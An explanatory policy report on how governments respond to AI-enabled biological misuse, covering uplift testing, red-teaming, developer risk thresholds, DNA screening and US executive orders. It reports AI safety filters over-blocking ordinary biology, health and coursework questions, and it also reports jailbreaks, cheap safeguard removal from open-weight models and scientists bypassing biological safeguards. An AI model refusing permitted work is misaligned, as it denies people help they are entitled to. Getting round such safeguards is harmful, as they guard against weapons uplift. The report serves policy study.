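# Government and International Responses to AI-Enabled Biological Misuse

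## What governments are trying to prevent, and where they can step in

AI-enabled biological misuse is the use of an AI system to help plan, design, make or release a harmful biological agent, such as a virus, bacterium or toxin. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons, has been in force since 1975. Governments now also worry that AI systems could enable more people to make such weapons, or enable experts to make worse ones. Since 2023, governments and United Nations bodies have tested AI models, written rules for their developers, tightened oversight of laboratory research, set conditions on the sale of made-to-order DNA, paid for defences against outbreaks and raised the issue at treaty meetings.

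The potential harm depends on the biological agent. RAND (2026), an American policy research institute, built its biosecurity strategy around events at least ten times the size of the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed about 7 million people by confirmed counts. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who led that work, points out that the natural influenza pandemic of 1918 came close to that scale, killing an estimated 50 to 100 million people in under two years. Toxins do not spread from person to person, and the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that any attack with an AI-designed toxin would stay local. A strategy for pandemics gives priority to agents that spread, so it is a poor guide to setting priorities for toxin attacks.

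### Two kinds of AI system

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of tasks, including biology. A biological AI tool, also called a biological design tool, uses biological data to predict or design sequences or molecules. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 protein structures determined by experiment.

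*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes two risks, and most later policy papers use the same distinction. The first is that language models could widen access by explaining existing knowledge and giving instructions, so that a person with little training might get further than before. Researchers call this help uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with ordinary resources such as the internet. The second is that biological design tools could raise the ceiling of harm, because a skilled user might design something worse than anything now available. In the paper's worst case, both happen, and more people become able to cause the greater harm. Guerra adds a concern that applies to both risks, which she calls circumvention: an AI system might help someone get past the controls on dangerous materials.

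Biological tools have advanced since the National Academies committee reviewed them. In 2025 the committee found that existing tools could design or redesign simple toxins, but could model only a few of the features that make a known pathogen more virulent, partly because of a lack of data. No tool could design a virus from scratch. Then in August 2026, the Hindustan Times reported, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said that generative AI had helped to compose complete working genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infect and kill *E. coli* bacteria. The committee's finding about designing viruses from scratch therefore no longer holds for viruses that infect bacteria. The result does not show whether anyone could do the same for a virus that infects people, which is much harder because it requires predicting how the virus would cause disease and spread.

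The distinction between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) can now operate biological AI tools and laboratory equipment from instructions in ordinary language. This might let people use design tools that they could not run unaided.

The distinction still matters to governments because different people build the two kinds of system. The most capable general-purpose models come from a small number of companies with very large computing budgets, so a regulator can contact each one directly. Biological tools can be small and cheap, many come from universities, and most are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A rule that applies only above some level of computing power or company revenue may not cover them at all.

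### From an intention to an attack

A biological attack involves five broad stages: planning, design, acquiring materials, production and release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step in a long process, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

AI has most to offer in planning and design, which are mostly work with information. Biologists engineer organisms in a cycle of designing something, building it, testing it and learning from the result. The National Academies committee found that AI tools contribute mainly to ideas and design, and help somewhat with analysing results. It did not find that the tools remove the bottleneck in turning a design into a physical thing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members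 of the US Congress, likewise notes that nobody knows whether an AI-generated DNA sequence does anything until somebody synthesises and tests it.

The later stages need things that a model cannot supply. Acquiring materials means dealing with suppliers, who can refuse. Production takes a laboratory, equipment, trained people and repeated experiments, all of which the Belfer Center at Harvard considers remaining barriers. Release is also a physical operation and can fail in its own ways. History partly supports this. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, observed that terrorists, apocalyptic groups and lone attackers have repeatedly tried biological attacks with limited success because the work is intrinsically hard (CNAS, 2024).

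That record comes from people without today's AI, however, and there are two reasons not to rely on it too heavily. First, some laboratories already run experiments with little or no human involvement, and the National Academies committee thought that better automated laboratories might ease the bottleneck in building and testing. Second, skill depends partly on advice, and a model may supply some of that advice by answering a novice's questions at the bench. Uplift trials are meant to measure how much this helps, but none covers the entire path from idea to release. Guerra concedes that this end-to-end risk is very hard to test and that researchers work from snapshots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that most dangerous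 thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

### RAND's layered strategy

Even if no stage has a barrier that stops everyone, a government can make each stage more difficult. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which RAND (2026) released on 18 August, follows this reasoning and sets out nine measures in four layers: three restrict access to information and AI tools, one screens materials, two detect misuse, and three cover deterrence and response. Each task that governments have taken up fits within these layers, although the layers do not correspond exactly to government departments.

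Restricting access covers safeguards in AI models, including open ones, and managed access, under which a developer gives sensitive capabilities only to users it has vetted. Governments have three tasks here: testing whether models give dangerous help, setting rules for the companies that build them, and overseeing biological tools, data and high-risk research. This layer also has the most obvious weaknesses. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that they were close to the leading commercial models in capability and that their safeguards could be removed easily and at little cost. Restrictions would also do little to hinder a state with its own weapons programme, but they do get in the way of legitimate scientists. The safety filters on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 blocked many ordinary biology questions at launch, and an update in August 2026 cut those false blocks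 by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times. To limit the burden on researchers, Guerra proposes tiered access, in which most biological data stays open and only the most dangerous datasets require proof of identity. Researchers already work this way with human genome data, to protect privacy.

The materials layer has one measure, wider screening of products and customers. Its main form is synthesis screening, in which a company that makes DNA or RNA to order checks both the sequence and the buyer before shipping. Governments have to decide who must screen and to what standard. Screening is only one of the nine measures, but it matters more than that suggests because it happens at the point where a digital design becomes a physical object, and it works whichever AI model the buyer used. However, it depends on recognising the sequence, and the National Academies committee warned that existing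 tools could design toxins that screening might miss.

Detection means monitoring the use of AI models in real time and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises the case for sharing, which is that a person's dealings with any one AI company or supplier may look harmless even when the pattern across all of them does not. No single company can see that pattern. Somebody has to receive, protect and act on the reports, which is part of organising policy at the centre of government. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) adds that information must flow both ways, because developers need government to tell them which threats to guard against, and agencies need access to commercial models to learn what the models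 can do.

Monitoring is limited because suspicious use does not always mean hostile intent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had bypassed its biological safeguards. The company did not claim that they meant harm.

The last layer is early warning of an outbreak, attribution (finding out who caused it) and rapid response. It includes government spending on surveillance, vaccines and stockpiles, and much of the work done through treaties and the UN, where states can investigate and condemn an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that these measures can also deter attacks, because an attacker who expects detection, exposure and a quick recovery has less to gain from trying. That reasoning fits states, which have territory and interests to lose, much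 better than the apocalyptic groups in the historical record, who may not mind exposure. RAND accordingly matches layers to attackers, with barriers to information and materials for individuals of limited means, and deterrence for states and well-funded groups.

RAND also found that several of the nine measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, because buyers can use suppliers in other countries and users can switch to foreign models. International coordination is therefore both a layer of its own and a requirement for the other layers. Some of the safeguards will take years to build.

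### The instruments governments use

Even a sound measure can reach very few people, because its reach depends on the legal form a government gives it. Governments repeatedly use six forms to address AI-enabled biological misuse.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have joined; firms and individuals only through those states' own laws | The other member states, through whatever procedure the treaty provides | A state can withdraw for itself; the members together can amend it |
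| Statute | Everyone within its terms, private firms included | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | The legislature, with a new law; in some countries a court |
| US executive order | Federal departments and agencies | The president, through the chain of command | The same or a later president; Congress or the courts |
| Funding condition | Whoever takes the money | The agency that pays | The administration in office, unless a statute fixes the condition |
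| Voluntary agreement | Those who sign, usually without legal force | Nobody, beyond publicity and pressure from other signatories | Any signatory, by leaving |
| UN resolution | General Assembly: members of the UN receive a recommendation. Security Council: its decisions bind all members | The Security Council, which can impose sanctions | A later resolution; in the Council any of the five permanent members can veto it |

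Within a country, statutes have the widest reach, but the United States has few that address AI-enabled biological misuse. The Congressional Research Service finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity. Enforceable penalties exist mainly under the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins, and Congress has passed no law giving any agency broad authority over AI. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a DNA screening bill, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026 (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Scientists, former officials and technologists called for a mandatory screening law in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

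Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders more quickly than Congress can pass and repeal laws. President Biden signed a broad order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on biological research called for a new policy on DNA screening, but the White House issued the policy 15 months after the order's deadline, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The delay carried no legal penalty. Plans have even less force than orders. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* praises for its attention to biosecurity, takes effect only where agencies turn it into rules or spending.

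An administration can set rules for private laboratories without waiting for Congress by attaching conditions to federal funding. The White House did this in April 2024. ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page of the US health department, describes a requirement that scientists with federal life sciences grants buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the framework. The November 2026 policy is also a funding condition, so it does not cover laboratories that take no federal money.

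Voluntary agreements cover much of what binding rules do not. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA companies, has long had a common protocol for checking orders and customers. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government set up in autumn 2026, combines £100 million of public money with promises of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Belfer Center objects to relying on such arrangements because they differ from company to company and weaken under competition, since a firm saves money by skipping a safeguard. They can still be a first step toward binding rules, as when US funding rules adopted screening practices that the industry had begun on its own.

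### Main events, 2023 to November 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- 29 April 2024: The White House publishes its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 5 May 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
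- 29 January 2026: Senator Cotton introduces S. 3741 on DNA screening.
- 3 June 2026: Scientists, technologists and former officials publish an open letter asking for mandatory DNA screening.
- July 2026: The White House releases its policy on high-risk life sciences research.
- 18 August 2026: RAND publishes its layered biosecurity strategy.
- Autumn 2026: The United Kingdom sets up its AI Biosecurity Lab.
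- 5 November 2026: The White House issues its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening.

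## Testing whether AI models raise the risk

Before a government restricts an AI model, it has to find out whether the model changes what an attacker can do. A model that explains virology well may add nothing if the same person could have learned as much from textbooks and videos. Testers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other sources alone. They can give the model an exam, ask experts to try to get dangerous help from it, watch novices use it at a computer, or watch novices use it in a laboratory. Each method is more realistic than the one before but usually slower, and very few testers have tried the laboratory method.

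### Question sets and expert red-teaming

One widely used benchmark, or exam for AI models, is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, written by the nonprofit SecureBio. SecureBio wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing experiments rather than by reading. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. By May 2026 the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

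Such an exam is most informative when the model fails it, because a model that knows less than the experts probably cannot stand in for one. A developer can then release it with some confidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that companies relied on this reasoning until early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists. A high score does not prove that a model can stand in for an expert, because the exam supplies a well-phrased question, whereas a novice in trouble may not know what to ask or whether to believe the answer. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of how far such measurements are from an estimate of real risk. Developers have begun to write exams that look more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, presents 100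 tasks in which a model must interpret raw results from routine experiments.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, often a version without its safeguards, so that the test measures the model's abilities rather than its filters. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to seek sensitive, unpublished information about biological threats. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This verdict rests on the judgement of two people, both chosen by OpenAI. OpenAI withheld the details for the good reason that publishing them could draw attention to dangerous ideas, but this means outsiders cannot check the result. Most red-teaming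 in biology has the same problem, because more alarming findings have to be published in less detail.

### What the government testers do

The US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. Presidential orders and plans direct much of its work. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both were called "AI Safety Institutes" until they were renamed in 2025.

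Their first joint test, published in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institutes examined the model before its release and compared it with an earlier version and two OpenAI models. It scored below human experts on biological research questions, but beat them in some cases when the testers gave it bioinformatics software. The testers also tried jailbreaks, prompts intended to get a model to answer what its developer meant it to refuse, and some worked.

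The US institute had access because Anthropic and OpenAI had signed voluntary agreements that covered testing before and after release. Testing before release gives a developer time to fix what the testers find. Testing after release can take longer and can include models from companies that have signed no agreement, if the public can use or download those models. Some developers now have legal duties to assess their own models, but under a voluntary agreement with a government tester, the company still decides whether to release a model.

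UK AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably generate scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times. This finding is stronger than the one from 2024, but it concerns written instructions, which someone still has to carry out. The institute also publishes its testing software, Inspect, so that other researchers can run comparable tests. Britain has since added an AI Biosecurity Lab. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

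The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence for governments. It says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. This does not mean that anyone had observed a novice succeed.

### Novices at a computer

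Uplift trials address that gap by comparing people with and without access to a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of tasks. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without models.

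Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a little more than a threefold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' accuracy rose from 5% to 28% with models, above the experts' 22%. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on a test of human pathogens (41% to 31%), but lower on a test of molecular biology (25% to 33%). The comparison slightly favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models.

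Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the models scored 49%, about twice as much as the novices who used them. Some novices evidently ignored good advice or failed to ask for it, so uplift depends on the user's skill as well as the model's ability, and may grow as people get used to the tools.

Models made a clear difference on every set of tasks except one, for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. On that set, participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the main advantage of having a model, which was finding the right source. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

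The researchers also looked for signs that safeguards had hindered participants. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no indication of difficulty. That is a poor result for the safeguards of mid-2025, though developers have since tightened many of them.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, led the trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

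Participants had to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The researchers had registered the main measure of success in advance, so they could not choose a flattering one later. That measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the stand-in virus.

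Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that models helped or hindered. In a forecasting study that accompanied the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with models and 12% without.

The model group appeared to do somewhat better on the individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but that comparison excludes everyone who dropped out and is one of several the researchers made.

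Hong and colleagues also tracked people's progress through 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the model group had reached that point. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance. So the AI models probably got more people started and helped them get further, although they did not increase the number who finished within eight weeks.

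### What a trial of this size can detect

The trial was large enough to detect a very big effect on completion, but not a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, or roughly 14 people against 31. At those rates, the trial would have had a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. Only nine people finished across both groups, and two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one, so it falls quickly, and that with so few finishers one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

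At the internet group's success rate, if models doubled the odds of finishing, about 12% of model users would finish, or nine or ten people instead of five. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like theirs would detect such an effect only 36% of the time. If models tripled the odds, about 13 model users would finish, and the trial would detect the effect roughly three times in four. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

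The interval around the main result is another reason not to treat the trial as proof that models gave no help. The model group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

After the trial ended, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. Their best estimate was that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the true effect is positive. This estimate uses far more information than the count of nine finishers, but the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. The results suggest that mid-2025 models probably gave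 novices modest help with each task and almost certainly did not transform what they could do.

Even a much larger trial of the same design would not test everything involved in making a weapon. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project.

### Why the results differ

The two studies tested models of the same generation, so progress in AI cannot explain why one found a large gain and the other almost none. Safeguards cannot explain the difference either, because the laboratory trial used models with their safety filters switched off.

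| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Written questions and coding tasks | Physical laboratory tasks |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Measure of success | Accuracy of the answer | Completion of all three core tasks |
| Internet alone | About 5% | 6.6% |
| With models | About 17% | 5.2% |

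One reason is that a participant in a computer-based test can score a point by copying a correct answer from the model, while a participant in a laboratory still has most of the work to do after getting the answer. A single bad decision can ruin weeks of that work. Wrong answers from the model also cause bigger setbacks in a laboratory. Joe Torres, who helped to lead the laboratory trial, told the Hindustan Times that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

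Ordinary internet resources also worked better than many people had assumed, which left less for a model to add. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without AI, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching a procedure may teach it better than reading about it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, complicates the conclusion many observers drew from the trial, that hands-on skill is the main barrier. The analysis examined participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which is a computational problem.

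Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. The notebooks showed that many had requested a mix of correct and incorrect pieces, then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt. Of those, 29 also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded. The success rate among people who used the right pieces and a suitable method was therefore 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. These people may already have been more capable, so 41% probably overstates how well the others would have done. Still, much of the failure occurred before the steps that required manual skill, and bad advice from the models contributed to it.

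Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that earlier models made, and that they cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This forecast is reasonable, but better advice may not lead more people to finish the laboratory work. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

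The delay comes partly from the method. Setting up the 2025 trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to interpret the results of quicker exams. Skilled staff are harder to find than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, and most of the cost is fixed, so testing an extra model adds little. Testing whether models help experts with new designs will be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no standard measure of success for original research.

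### What developers report about their 2026 models

There is no recent laboratory trial, so judgements about current models come mostly from the companies that make them. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, covers new weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. The company applied real-time filters, controls on who could bypass them and protection against theft of the model, and rated the remaining catastrophic risk as very low but not negligible.

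Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The old threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, while the new one covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic stated in its August risk report that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Those models might have met the old one. There may be good technical reasons for the change, since "significantly help" is vague. But a government can take little assurance from a threshold that a company can reword as its models approach it.

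OpenAI has a comparable scale. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, and the company must have safeguards in place before release. Its newer tests cover more than help for novices. A firm called Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated multi-week laboratory project on harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. Turner quotes OpenAI's admission that it has no threshold yet for a concerning result, so the test can add to knowledge but cannot yet lead to a decision.

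Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning if they see the evidence behind it. SecureBio published a pilot review of one of Anthropic's risk reports and is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 report. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers of access, does narrowly defined investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR, in the highest tier, has access close to that of an employee and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

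The review is still better than none, because SecureBio knows the field and wrote some of its main tests. But the developer picks the reviewer and can prevent publication, so when no findings are published, readers cannot tell whether there were any. Government testers are in a stronger position, at least in principle, because they do not depend on the developer for work.

### The dispute over the size of the risk

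Sceptics make several arguments, and the evidence supports some more than others. An early argument was that models only repeat what a search engine can find. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, SecureBio researcher Jasper Götting replies that having everything assembled in answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The computer study supports him, since its control group did much worse despite having access to the whole internet.

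David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. This explains the historical record well but is less reassuring about the future. AI may supply the expertise to the few who have the motive, and uplift trials cannot measure how many such people there are.

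The argument about laboratory skill is more contested. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology and immunology at the University of Michigan, says in the Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. The newspaper adds that nobody learns from a textbook alone how to work out why an experiment failed and fix it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) disagree in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The 2025 trial partly supports both sides. Very few novices completed the whole sequence, but most could manage cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. If the skill barrier is low even without AI, the danger is greater than the sceptics think, but AI is responsible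 for less of it. A government would then do more good by controlling materials and laboratories than by restricting models.

Some critics accept that there is a risk but object to the harm the response does to legitimate work. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 essay by an anonymous biologist, argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological danger with little public evidence that its models are competent at biology. The biologist fears that strict filters and heavy regulation would slow the search for new medicines, and describes safeguards that blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The essay relies more on argument than data, and its complaint about evidence is weaker now that several studies have appeared. Its point about harm to legitimate work holds however the other disputes turn out, since every false alarm blocks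 some of that work.

Data on real misuse have not settled whether AI models raise the risk either. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic's September 2026 report on scientists who had bypassed its safeguards counted about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity over 30 days. The report described five in detail but did not establish intent. Trials with novices do not show how much a model helps people like these, who already have laboratory experience.

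### Which result should trigger which action

Given this uncertainty, a government has to decide in advance how much evidence it needs before acting. If it waits for a trial to show that more novices finish the trial's tasks with AI help, dangerous models may already have been on sale for a year. A government that acted on the models' exam scores would already have restricted every leading model, including for scientists who use them to study disease.

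In October 2026, Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, proposed a way to decide when an AI risk is serious enough to act on. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), he recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to alert the president at once. Panjabi advised him to wait, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the signal, and the hospital data did not show it. An agreed signal keeps officials from ignoring a real emergency or escalating a false one. Panjabi argues that AI has no comparable signal. The voluntary accord that AI companies had just signed at the White House largely leaves the decision to them.

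He suggests three signals that should each trigger an action. If somebody without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release. If somebody orders an AI-generated sequence of concern (a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) or runs one through an automated laboratory, developers of biological design tools should have to add watermarks and ways to trace the tools' output. If AI is proven to have substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, governments should expand screening at DNA companies, at laboratories that run experiments remotely for customers, and for benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a buyer's own laboratory.

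The three signals are well chosen because they all concern the step from information to physical work, where there is the least evidence and the potential harm is greatest. A model merely answering a dangerous question is not one of them, because that happens too often to be a useful signal.

The pairing of signals with actions is less convincing. Independent testing shows whether novices can solve expert problems, so a government that waits for that signal before requiring the tests may never see it. Tracing has the same problem, because without it a DNA company may not be able to tell that an AI tool designed the sequence in an order. Governments would have to adopt these two measures first and respond to the signals with something stronger, such as limits on who can use a model. Expanded screening is a proper response to the third signal, but it would take time to put in place and is useful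 even if the signal never comes.

Panjabi also gives no numbers and names nobody to make the decision. Two officials could look at the same studies and disagree about whether the first signal has already appeared, and so about whether to act. Novices with models beat virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but the same kind of help did not get more novices through the laboratory tasks. To prevent such disagreement, a government would have to specify the task, the comparison group and the size of effect that counts. METR says the implications of a result such as a 15-percentage-point increase would now be easier to judge, because the 2025 trial showed how well novices do without AI. A trial would also have to be large enough to detect an effect of the size the government chose, or a real effect could be mistaken for no effect.

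METR separates the decision about when a developer should start building a safeguard from the decision about when it must have one working, while Panjabi's scheme treats them as one. Filters for biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so the work has to start before any trial shows a need. Early use also gives a developer time to reduce the false alarms that scientists complain about. A government could therefore ask for preparation based on exam scores and impose the more burdensome restrictions only on evidence from trials. This approach depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release, which a company can do when people use the model through its own servers. The approach does not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, so any test meant to affect the decision has to come before release.

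## Organising the response in the White House

Officials need to watch for any agreed signal for action on AI and biology, such as the three Panjabi proposes, and be able to order a response. In the United States that work falls to the White House, because no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post story, describes biosecurity as a sprawling field that includes laboratory security, public health and diplomacy. The Department of Commerce tests AI models, the Department of Homeland Security assesses threats, and the Department of Health and Human Services prepares for outbreaks.

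A president can direct these agencies through written orders, which usually set deadlines. Someone then has to press the agencies to meet those deadlines and settle disagreements between them. Since 2023, two presidents have issued several orders and plans on AI and biological research, while the number of White House staff who do this follow-up work on biology has fallen sharply.

### Orders and deadlines, 2023 to 2025

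Four documents from these years gave agencies work to do on biology. The table lists the main tasks.

| Document | Task | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Assess how AI could add to CBRN threats | April 2024 | On time, by the White House's account |
| Executive Order 14110 | Write a framework for screening DNA orders | April 2024 | Published 29 April 2024 |
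| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Use AI and powerful computers to improve biosecurity | June 2025 | Unclear |
| National security memorandum | Start a pilot programme for classified biological tests | July 2025 | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14292, May 2025 | Replace the DNA screening framework | August 2025 | Published 5 November 2026 |
| Executive Order 14292 | Replace the policy on dangerous research | September 2025 | Published July 2026 |
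| Executive Order 14292 | Write a strategy for research without federal funding | November 2025 | At least partly undone |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Three biosecurity measures | No deadline | Partly done |

In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make CBRN weapons, and the Department of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write the DNA screening framework. Developers of the largest AI models had to report to the government on their training and safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, this requirement applied above 10²³ computing operations, a thousandth of the general threshold, so it could cover models much smaller than a leading chatbot.

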